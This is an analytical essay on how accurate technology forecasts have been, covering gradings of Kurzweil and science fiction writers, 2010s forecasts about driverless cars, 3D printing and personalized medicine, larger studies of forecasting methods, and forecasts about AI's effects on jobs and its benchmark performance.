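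Loose definitions can make a prediction true before anyone makes it. Kurzweil said in 2005 that computers would disappear as distinct objects by 2010. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out that if smartphones count as disappearance, this had already happened when he said it, since the BlackBerry phone came out in 2002.

Like Kurzweil, the futurist Andy Hines graded his own forecasts generously. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, he rated 66% of his forecasts from the 1990s correct and another 22% "essentially correct", and judged Kurzweil's self-assessment basically sound.

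Luu's 7% is also for a different set of predictions. He used Wikipedia's list because a business partner of Kurzweil's had cited it to support the 86%, but more than half of its entries are for 2019, and those were much less accurate. When Armstrong repeated his exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019, 52% of the marks were plainly "false", and marks on the "false" side outnumbered those on the "true" side by almost three to one.

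Luu objected to how people read that second exercise. Karnofsky had pooled all the marks and reported that 12% were "true", but Luu thought the pooled figures meaningless because volunteers could skip statements. He averaged the marks for each statement instead, and only 3 of the 105 averages (3%) rounded to "true".

His method is harsh because a few dissenters can pull a statement's average away from "true". If each statement takes the mark that most volunteers gave it, 14 of the 105 (13%) are true, almost the same as the pooled figure. Armstrong had also checked the 2013 results by averaging over volunteers instead of marks, which made very little difference. Luu's stronger point is that Karnofsky treated "weakly true" as a success.

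### One prediction under seven rules

Kurzweil and his critics agree that his forecast about driverless cars failed, so it shows how much the grading rules matter. His prediction for 2009 read, "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel." A car would lock on to sensors in the highway and the driver could relax, but local roads would still be mostly conventional.

| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
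|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's own marking | Wrong | Self-driving cars were still experimental, so he was "about ten years off" |
| As written, every part required | Wrong | Nobody could sit back on a highway in 2009 |
| Split into separate statements | Half right | The roads were not intelligent, but local roads were indeed conventional |
| Partial credit | Partly right | Some cars could already keep their distance from the car ahead |
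| Lateness forgiven | Right by 2025 | Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, though it paused them a year later |
| "In use" includes a demonstration | Right before the book came out | In 1997 engineers ran cars along magnets buried in a San Diego freeway |
| Stated mechanism required | Wrong, even in 2026 | The cars carry their own sensors, and the roads are ordinary |

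One of Armstrong's volunteers wrote in the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil* that he had scored the roads forecast as two separate predictions, marking the intelligent roads false and the conventional local roads true. He thought the true one was trivial but had no rule for excluding it.

Luu also gave Dixon credit for predictions that came true for reasons other than the ones Dixon stated, though he says a stricter reader would not.

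Scores also depend on how many times the same mistake is counted. Kurzweil's review counts the intelligent highway as one prediction out of 147, so it lowers his score by 0.7 of a percentage point. Luu's list has four entries about self-driving cars or the roads for them, spread over three dates. If all four were among the 59 predictions he counted, the same mistaken belief accounts for almost 7% of the total. Easy predictions can also inflate a score, and Luu notes that Kurzweil's few successes included predicting that the world economy would keep growing.

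### What would count as a good record?

Karnofsky reached his favourable verdict in the same year as Luu, but he graded different futurists. Arb Research, a consultancy he worked with, collected 475 files covering about a third of the non-fiction of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. It extracted every prediction it could find and had contractors score them. The table covers those that looked at least 30 years ahead. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine* leaves ambiguous cases and near misses out of its percentages, and the last column counts them as wrong.

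| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving those out | Share right, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Luu would exclude the ambiguous cases but count a near miss as a miss, so his figures would fall between the last two columns. He accepts that all three writers would still score higher than the futurists he graded.

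His more serious complaints were about what Arb counted as a prediction. One passage marked "unambiguously right" said computers "may well" foster human creativity. Another was a string of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport. A third said pollution, already a growing worry, would become more apparent. Arb noted that the predictions were usually very vague. Most had no date, so Arb gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Many of these would be too vague to grade by the standards used for the 2010s forecasts.

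Arb offered readers $5 for each score they got it to change, a better safeguard than Armstrong's volunteers had. Karnofsky admitted that he did not always agree with the scoring.

Karnofsky and Luu could disagree even with identical scores because they were asking different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether trying to foresee the distant future is hopeless, as part of an argument for taking forecasts of advanced AI seriously. For him, being right about 40% of the time on surprising claims is encouraging. Luu, who distrusts those AI forecasts, wanted to know whether a reader could rely on what the futurists said, and a 40% success rate is a poor basis for that.

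The verdict depends largely on how sure the forecasters were. About 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were right. Muehlhauser read the book as expressing 90–95% confidence and concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky agreed that such forecasters were overconfident but thought their ideas were still worth hearing.

Asimov's predictions can look terrible or unremarkable depending on how confident he was, which he never stated. Of his 52 clear-cut predictions, 29 failed. On the Brier score, 0 is perfect and always saying 50% gets 0.25. If he was certain of every prediction, his score is 29/52, or 0.56. If he had said "44% likely" each time, his score would be 0.44 × 0.56, or about 0.25.

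Neither score shows whether Asimov had any skill, since that depends on how unlikely his claims looked when he made them. Armstrong wrote that even a 30% success rate was much better than chance. When readers asked how he had calculated chance, he replied that his comparison was a subjective impression, because the predictions were too varied to give a base rate.

Arb tried to deal with this by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). On predictions rated 4 or 5, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, Asimov 10 and 11, and Heinlein 1 and 16. These results are the best evidence for Karnofsky's view of Clarke and Asimov, and against any general claim about futurists, since Heinlein's difficult predictions were almost all wrong.

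But the people rating the difficulty of the predictions did so decades later, when most of the outcomes were common knowledge, and successes tend to look obvious afterwards. Armstrong's readers disagreed about Kurzweil's prediction that China would become a powerful economic player. One called it quite obvious, and another answered that China could have stagnated at any point, as Japan did.

### What do these gradings say about the 2010s?

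The futurists' percentages are a poor guide to how often a carmaker or a market analyst will be right. Almost all of these books and essays predate 2010, and the three science fiction writers looked at least 30 years ahead. They described whole societies, whereas most 2010s forecasts covered one product or market over ten years or less. Unlike Asimov, a company can also help make its own forecast come true.

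Some of the older predictions cover the same technologies. Dixon expected that by 2010 doctors would in effect have to defer to a computer's diagnosis, for fear of being sued. Kaku expected that by 2020 doctors would eliminate many genetic diseases by injecting the correct gene. These two forecasts and Kurzweil's highway prediction had failed or were well behind schedule by the mid-2010s, when new forecasters were setting dates for driverless cars and for the genetic revolution in medicine. Anyone could have looked up the earlier failures, though they did not prove that the new dates were wrong.

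The most useful thing to carry over is the effect of the rules. The 33 gradable forecasts about driverless cars, 3D printing and personalized medicine, leaving out Brooks's list, give very different success rates under different rules:

| Technology | Gradable forecasts | Met on time | Also counting those met late | Also counting those partly met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 15 | 0 (0%) | 4 (27%) | 7 (47%) |
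| 3D printing | 10 | 2 (20%) | 5 (50%) | 7 (70%) |
| Personalized medicine | 8 | 2 (25%) | 4 (50%) | 6 (75%) |
| All three | 33 | 4 (12%) | 13 (39%) | 20 (61%) |

A strict grader could report that 12% of these forecasts came true, which is close to Luu's figure for Dixon, while a generous one could report 61% from the same facts. Rankings change less with the grading rule than the percentages do. Driverless cars come last under every rule, and Heinlein comes last of the three writers whether or not near misses count against him.

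## Which features of a forecast went with accuracy?

By December 2026, 13 of the 33 gradable forecasts about driverless cars, 3D printing and personalized medicine had come true, four of them on time. If those 13 shared a feature when they were published, readers could look for it in new forecasts. The obvious candidates are the reasoning, the forecaster's financial stake, the kind of claim and the number of years the forecast allowed.

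The table below counts the outcomes for each feature. The 33 forecasts are this reference's own selection and lean towards famous promises, so the counts can't be generalized to other forecasts. The reasoning comes from the last column of the three earlier tables. Forecasters count as having a stake if they make, sell or invest in the thing they forecast. This rule excludes market analysts, although they sell reports to the industry, and Francis Collins, although his agency depended on public support for genetics.

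The forecasts fall into three categories: first instance, size and share. A forecast of $6.5 billion in revenue counts as a size claim because it predicts more than a first instance but doesn't give a share of anything. Only five forecasts give a share, such as "10% of all cars" or "most of us". If a forecast has two parts, its category and deadline are those of the harder part.

| Feature | Forecasts | Met | Met late | Partly met | Missed |
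|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: anecdote | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Reasoning: trend | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Reasoning: mechanism | 11 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Reasoning: none given | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Financial stake | 15 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| No financial stake | 18 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claim: first instance | 14 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Claim: size | 14 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Claim: share | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
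| Allowed 5 years or less | 14 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Allowed between 5 and 10 years | 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Allowed 10 years or more | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No exact deadline | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All forecasts | 33 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 13 |

### Did it matter how the forecaster reasoned?

Six of the eight trend-based forecasts came true on time or late, compared with seven of the other 25. Eight forecasts drawn at random from the 33 would include six or more that came true only about once in 38 draws. The table has 13 groups, though, so one of them could easily stand out by luck. Five of the eight trend-based forecasts are also about 3D printing, and two firms, Gartner and Wohlers Associates, made four of those five. Still, the pattern holds within 3D printing, where four of the five trend-based forecasts came true and only one of the other five did. It also holds for cars and medicine together,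 where two of the three trend-based forecasts came true and six of the other 20 did.

The $1,000 genome is the best evidence for forecasting from trends. Collins had a measured series of sequencing prices and predicted its next few points. The World Economic Forum's forecast for printed consumer goods is evidence against it. The council supported the forecast with the 68% rise in printer shipments in 2014, but printer shipments are a poor guide to how many forks and shoes people will print. The council also valued the whole industry of 3D-printing materials and services at $3.3 billion. Five percent of American spending on goods is now about $300 billion, some 90 times as much, so the industry would have had to grow 57% a year for ten years, which looks possible only if one expects the 68% boom to continue.

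Two of the nine anecdote-based forecasts came true. Anecdotes often fail because they are about something different from the forecast, as many in the Forum's document are. The Forum supported its forecast of the first robotic pharmacist with Baxter, a factory robot that had sold out its first production run. It supported the forecast that AI would carry out 30% of corporate audits with IBM's Watson diagnosing lung cancer. For driverless cars, it cited a British government promise to change road regulations, which was weak evidence of how many driverless cars Americans would own. The clearest failure of this kind among the graded forecasts is the printed liver, which was supported by a printed vertebra.

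Vinod Khosla also relied on Watson, specifically its win at Jeopardy!, when he forecast a phone that would beat the average doctor of 2012. The forecast came true, but through chatbots that used a different technology, and Watson's win gave him little help in predicting how or when it would happen.

Only 2 of the 11 mechanism-based forecasts came true, no better than the forecasts based on anecdotes. This is surprising, because stating the steps to an outcome should make a forecast more accurate. The failures show why it often didn't.

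Some forecasts relied on a mechanism that was wrong. Collins expected whole-genome sequencing to find rare variants with large effects, but most of what it found was common variants with tiny effects. More often the mechanism was right but incomplete. John Zimmer of Lyft argued convincingly that a private car is expensive to leave parked all day, but his forecast also needed driverless cars, which weren't ready. Human Longevity had the machines to sequence huge numbers of genomes but lacked the customers.

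A chain of plausible steps is also less likely than it feels. Suppose Zimmer's forecast needed working cars, legal permission, enough vehicles, a competitive price and willing passengers, all within five years. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

A forecaster who explains only the strongest step, and says nothing about the other four, will sound much surer than that.

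Forecasts whose reasoning started from an obstacle did better. Lux Research started from the limits of printing materials and speed, and its forecast was met. Tim Laseter and Jeremy Hutchison-Krupat started from the economics of factories and were half right. Rodney Brooks reasoned the same way and was right on six of the seven forecasts that can be settled. His forecasts are not in the count because most of them say "not before". This is weak evidence for a rule. People who start from obstacles usually predict less change or later change, and for technologies this overhyped, any reason for predicting less would have looked good.

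### Did a financial stake make forecasts worse?

At first sight it did, a little. Five of the 15 forecasts by people with a stake came true, against 8 of the 18 by people without one. But most of the forecasters with a stake were talking about driverless cars, where almost everyone did badly. Splitting the set by technology makes the difference vanish:

- For driverless cars, 3 of 11 forecasts with a stake came true, and 1 of 4 without.
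- For 3D printing and medicine, 2 of 4 with a stake came true, and 7 of 14 without.

General Motors, which made its promise to investors, is a fair example of the worry that companies are too hopeful about their own products. But IHS Automotive, which sold no cars, was also far too hopeful, as were the Forum's respondents, who had no product to promote.

Having a stake in the outcome may still make forecasts less accurate, even though this set doesn't show that effect. The groups are very small, and someone with a stake may choose which forecasts to publish.

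### Were first instances easier to predict than shares?

Only five of the 14 forecasts of a first instance came true, including the $1,000 genome, though such forecasts ought to come true more easily because the event needs to happen only once. One reason for the failures is that some of the events, such as printing a liver, were not yet possible.

None of the five forecasts that predicted a share, such as a percentage or a majority, came true, even late. The Forum predicted that 10% of cars would be driverless, but people replace their cars too slowly for that to have happened in time. Zimmer predicted that driverless cars would provide a majority of Lyft rides, which required a fleet that nobody had. Collins came closest with his forecast that "most of us" would have affordable genome sequencing and that doctors would consult the results.

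Forecasts of market size did best, with 8 of 14 coming true, though six of those eight came true late. A market that keeps growing will eventually pass almost any figure a forecaster names, such as Gartner's 5.6 million 3D printers a year. Growth alone may never fulfill a forecast of a share, because a share cannot exceed 100% and depends on the size of the total.

The link between accuracy and the length of the deadline is harder to interpret. Only 1 of the 14 forecasts with deadlines of five years or less came true on time, compared with 2 of the 8 with ten years or more. Lux was right with a deadline more than twelve years away, while General Motors missed one that was two years away. This doesn't mean that distant events are easier to predict, because the short deadlines in this set mostly come from companies announcing products, and they leave little room for setbacks.

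The late column is also unfair to the long forecasts, which have had less time to come true late. A forecast due in 2017 has had nine years since its due date, compared with one year for a forecast due in 2025. This may be the only reason none of the eight long forecasts is graded "met late".

### Why can't the set separate these features?

The features tended to occur together. Seven of the nine forecasts based on anecdotes came from people with a stake, while seven of the eight based on trends came from people without one. People with a stake made eight of the 14 forecasts with short deadlines, but only one of the eight with long deadlines. Elon Musk's forecast that an owner could summon a Tesla across the country was about his own product, used a parking feature as evidence and had a two-year deadline.

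The set has no forecast by an outsider who relied on a demonstration and allowed only a few years. Such a forecast would help show whether relying on a demonstration or having a stake made forecasts less accurate. The 33 forecasts cannot cover all 96 possible combinations of four kinds of reasoning, two kinds of stake, three kinds of claim and four time bands.

Knowing the outcome also affects the coding, because a forecast that came true can look like a careful mechanism and one that failed like an excited anecdote. Two cases could reasonably be coded differently. Khosla's forecast about phones is under "anecdote" because of Watson, but his essay also argued from what software can remember, which is a mechanism. General Motors' forecast is under "trend" because the company cited test results and falling costs, but a sceptic might call the tests a demonstration and code it as an anecdote.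 If both moved, trends would have 5 successes out of 7, anecdotes 2 out of 9 and mechanisms 3 out of 12. Trends would still be well ahead, but mechanisms would be slightly ahead of anecdotes instead of behind them. The person who did the coding also knew the outcomes when choosing which cases to test.

A better design would give the forecasts to coders who don't know how they turned out. Finding such coders is nearly impossible for driverless cars, which people can see on the street, but quite feasible for obscure forecasts from old reports.

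### What have larger studies found?

Fye and colleagues studied about 300 forecasts. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast's time horizon early or late, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. By that measure, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

They also found that forecasts drawing on experts predicted the largest number of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when events would happen. This fits Luke Muehlhauser's impression in the post *Futurism's Track Record*. He thought futurists were good at judging what would become feasible, but too optimistic about dates and poor at guessing which working inventions would make commercial sense.

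In a 2012 follow-up study for the Pentagon, Fye's co-author Carie Mullins and her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy. Six of eight forecasting methods beat a random guess, and numerical trends did best. But no combination of the recorded features could predict which forecasts would succeed.

Muehlhauser then commissioned a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from farming to population. Her team verified 435 and analysed 423, using the same 30% rule.

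| Method | Successes | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 | 78 | 49% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 | 36 | 42% |
| Models | 41 | 107 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 40 | 128 | 31% |
| Random guess | | | 21% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 58 | 17% |

Trend forecasts were again the most accurate, which is the best independent support for the pattern in the 2010s forecasts. But this study has an overlap problem too, because each method's forecasts came from very few documents. All but one of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, and all the qualitative trends came from one NASA report. The quantitative trends came from three documents, with success rates of 68% (NASA), 43% (UN population figures) and 20% (a UN forecast for agriculture). Success rates varied more among those three documents than between quantitative trends and expert forecasts, so the subject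 or the authors may matter more than the method.

Mullins also concluded that all the methods beat a random guess, but her figures don't support this, since experts scored 17% and the guess scored 21%. Her test showed only that experts were not clearly worse than guessing. The random guess is also open to question because it depends on how long a window the imaginary guesser may choose from, and Muehlhauser didn't find it convincing.

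In this study, success rates varied little with the forecast's horizon. They were 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that. Part of the reason may be that the scoring rule allows three years' error on a ten-year forecast and nine on a thirty-year one, so similar success rates mean larger errors on longer forecasts.

Mullins also found that forecasters were as likely to be too early as too late, unlike in the 2010s record. But she could calculate timing errors only for the 236 events that had happened. That left out nearly 200 that hadn't, and predictions of events that still haven't happened are usually too early. Her set also contains fewer product announcements than the 2010s record.

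Muehlhauser, who paid for the study, later warned against drawing major conclusions from it. The study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In the notes that Open Philanthropy published with his review, he gives the example of a 1975 forecast about the antennas at NASA's deep-space stations in 1985. The forecast was right about 1985, but the study marked it wrong by 13 years because the antennas had been in place since 1972.

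Four of the 2010s forecasts pass the 30% rule: Wohlers's 2012 revenue forecast, the $1,000 genome, Khosla's phone and the British government's 100,000 genomes. Lux's forecast fails because the industry's revenue reached $8.4 billion around 2018, seven years too soon. Seven other forecasts are still inside their windows, and three had no exact deadline. That leaves 4 successes out of 23, or 17%. Counting Baidu's and BI Intelligence's half-right forecasts would make it 26%. Both figures are below the 38–39% that Fye and colleagues found for forecasts of up to ten years, as expected given how these forecasts were selected.

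### Why do military forecasts score 76%?

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports far better results. It covers 81 forecasts about 2020, taken from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts for accuracy from 0 to 1, and the average across their 637 assessments was 0.76.

The difference lies mostly in what counted as success. A forecast was rated entirely true if, anywhere in the world, the system had passed its final tests as a prototype, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. It did not have to sell in large numbers. By that standard, Steve Mahan's ride in Austin would have been enough to make Sergey Brin's forecast entirely true.

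Kott and Perconti set the bar low because they wanted to judge the technology separately from politics, and armies often wait for a war before fielding new equipment. They also removed the hedges, so "it is possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". That is harsher on the forecasters than the rule used for the 2010s forecasts. The marking had some weaknesses. The assessors were civilian employees of the Army, which pays for research based on such forecasts, and they finished by 2018, before the deadline. Forecasters also lost no marks for technologies that nobody had forecast.

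Within the study, forecasts about sensors, communications and command systems averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar pattern in Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts. A panel judged about 80% of those on computers and communication correct, but fewer than half of those in any other field. Albright attributed the difference to falling costs and rising power, which were already visible trends in computing in 1967.

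Fye and colleagues also found computing and robotics easier to forecast, and could not explain why. Driverless cars are computing products, yet 2010s forecasts about them were less accurate than those for the other two technologies. Computing got cheaper on schedule, but the cars also had to handle floods, roadworks and school buses.

*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), written for the NATO Defense College, put accuracy at "76% or better". Its main lesson is that the figure depends on how accuracy is defined. In 2018, Kott and Perconti had reported 81% when a half-true forecast counted as a success, and 89% when a forecast only had to point to a promising field of research.

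### Do experts see further than other people?

Philip Tetlock's research avoids several of these problems. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked experts carefully worded questions about politics and economics, such as whether a country's growth would speed up. Each question had a fixed set of answers, so a random guesser's score was known exactly, and the experts gave their forecasts as probabilities.

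According to the Open Philanthropy notes, experts' forecasts one or two years ahead explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and their longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead, explained about 13%. For people forecasting outside their own field, the figure fell from about 14% to 13%. Experts' small early advantage was gone within five years. These figures are less dramatic than Tetlock's later claim that nobody can predict "anything ten years out beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

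Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) studied much longer horizons in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, which evaluated judgements that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, even 25 years ahead, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues also found that accuracy fell faster with distance on the subjects where specialists had no short-run advantage. In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock called the result on nuclear weapons a surprise.

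They deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. Countries rarely acquire nuclear weapons or change borders, so a forecaster who predicts "no change" is usually right, and the skill lies in spotting the exceptions.

None of these studies is an experiment. Muehlhauser notes that even a clear difference between two methods doesn't show that the method caused it, unless someone assigned forecasters to methods at random. He also found that most long-range forecasters had weak incentives to be accurate, because nobody planned to check their forecasts. Brooks (2019) is an exception, having promised in *Predictions Scorecard* to score his forecasts every year until 2050 without editing the original post, even to fix typos.

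### What should a reader ask about a new forecast?

Seven questions follow from this evidence. The support for each is labeled "strong" if it comes from several studies or plain arithmetic, and "weak" if it comes from a few cases or the studies disagree.

1. Does the forecast extend a series that measures the same thing it predicts? Strong. Trends did best in the 2010s set and in Mullins's studies, and they explain Albright's result for computers. The usual danger is a growth rate taken from a boom.
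2. If it names a share, could factories and buyers get there in time? Strong, because anyone can do the sum. All five share claims fell short, and the replacement rate of American cars was public in 2015.
3. Would one prototype make it true, or must ordinary people be using the thing? Strong. Much of the distance between 76% for military forecasts and 14% for long-range forecasts in Fye's study comes from the answer.
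4. Is the supporting story about the thing predicted, or about something easier? Weak. The vertebra and the liver are a vivid pair, but there are only nine anecdote-based forecasts, and most came from people selling a product.
5. Which step will take longest, and does the forecaster discuss it? Weak. Forecasts that began with an obstacle did better, but they were few and they predicted less.
6. How far away is the deadline? Weak beyond ten years. Fye and colleagues found a sharp fall in accuracy, Mullins in 2018 found none, and Tetlock's specialists kept their advantage on one subject for 25 years.
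7. Does the forecaster gain if people believe it? Weak. The difference disappeared once forecasts about the same technology were compared with each other.

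## How accurate have forecasts about AI itself been?

Most 2010s forecasts about driverless cars, 3D printing and personalized medicine were too early, but forecasts about AI itself have been wrong in both directions. People have usually expected AI to affect jobs sooner than it did, and have often expected it to do well on tests years later than it did.

### What happened to the radiologists?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped create modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*), and both deadlines have passed.

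This forecast was clearly wrong about the profession. The United States has about 10% more active radiologists than it had then, and the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that there is a huge shortage. Average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse, because American radiologists train for about five years after medical school. A hospital that took its last trainees in 2016 would have trained no new radiologists after about 2021.

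Hospitals are also short of the technologists who operate the scanners. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920, some 600 fewer than is normal for a labour market of its size, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026). Jones helps run training for technologists, and Hinton was not talking about them, but software that reads scans doesn't help much if nobody is available to take them.

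Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that narrower claim has held up better. AI systems now detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans up the queue, and some draft a preliminary interpretation, as Wu (2026) describes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*. Wu still expects radiologists to catch the software's mistakes. A fair grade is "partly met" for the claim about images and "missed" for the advice to stop training radiologists.

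Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and nobody has settled who is liable when software misses a tumour. An ageing population also needs more scans.

A simple formula shows how these facts fit together. If reading takes up a share $s$ of a radiologist's time and AI cuts the reading time by a share $g$, each radiologist can handle

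$$\frac{1}{1-sg}$$

times as many patients, provided the rest of the job grows in step. Suppose that reading takes half the day and AI halves it. Each radiologist can then handle a third more patients, and if demand also grows by a third, hospitals need exactly as many radiologists as before. Even software that did all the reading would only double what each one could do.

Other dated claims about AI and jobs are less informative. About three quarters of respondents to the World Economic Forum's 2015 survey expected AI to perform 30% of corporate audits by 2025. Auditors used plenty of software by then, but people still ran and signed the audits, so the forecast was wrong on any ordinary reading. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Nobody will be able to grade that warning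 even in 2030, because he said only that AI "could" do this.

### What did AI researchers expect in 2016?

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in May and June 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked every author at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach various milestones, and 352 of the 1,634 people replied. Some gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and others gave the probability that it would be reached by certain fixed years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the year in which the average reached 50% for seven of the 32 milestones.

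| Milestone | 50% year | When AI reached it | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | 0.9 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Later than forecast | above 1 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About 2023 | 0.9 |
| Write simple algorithms in the language Python | 2024 | 2021 | 0.6 |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About 2023 | 0.7 |
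| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Late 2025 | 0.3 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2026 | 0.2 |

The researchers did reasonably well on milestones that they expected within ten years. About half of all milestones should arrive before their 50% date, so the early poker and translation results don't count against the forecasts. The researchers did much worse on mathematics. In November 2025, about 24 years ahead of the survey's date, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best student had scored 90. Some of the grades are debatable, especially for translation and for the word "routinely" in the last row, but no reasonable reading would move the mathematics dates by decades. Laundry, the only physical task in the table, was also the only one achieved later than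 forecast.

The researchers later moved their dates, though not far enough. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from autumn 2023, a few months after GPT-4 came out, in which 2,778 researchers answered similar questions. They estimated that AI was 22 years from proving publishable theorems and 27 years from solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium problems.

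### How did forecasters misjudge the tests?

Forecasting contests are a cleaner test than surveys because the questions have exact answers and the forecasters have an incentive to get them right. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest with prize money for predicting AI performance on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The median forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025, and Steinhardt found the 52% forecast startlingly high.

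At the end of June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a model that scored 50.3% on MATH. The best score had risen about 43 points in a year, while the forecasters had expected a rise of six. Google had trained Minerva on scientific papers and web pages full of mathematics, and had it write out its working and give the answer it reached most often. MATH had come out only about five months before the contest, so the forecasters had almost no past scores to extrapolate from.

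Models also beat the forecast on MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, scoring 67.5% against a forecast of 57.1%. The forecast for a video-recognition test was nearly right. Progress was slower than forecast on the fourth benchmark, which measures how well image software resists deliberate attempts to fool it. The score was 66.6%, against a forecast of 70.4%.

Minerva's result was public for most of the next big forecasting exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes its 169 participants as a mix of subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They gave probabilities and wrote arguments to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

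The participants badly underestimated AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows. These are the probabilities they had put on what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
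| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both far worse than a forecast of 50% would have scored. Better language models produced all four outcomes, so the four mistakes are not independent. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as weapons and energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

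The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. They also expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was.

### Did forecasters learn from this?

The institute now runs a standing panel, LEAP, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduce in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It regularly collects forecasts from more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and from about 60 superforecasters. The panelists expect far less from AI than the heads of AI companies do.

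So far the panel has underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three.

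In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

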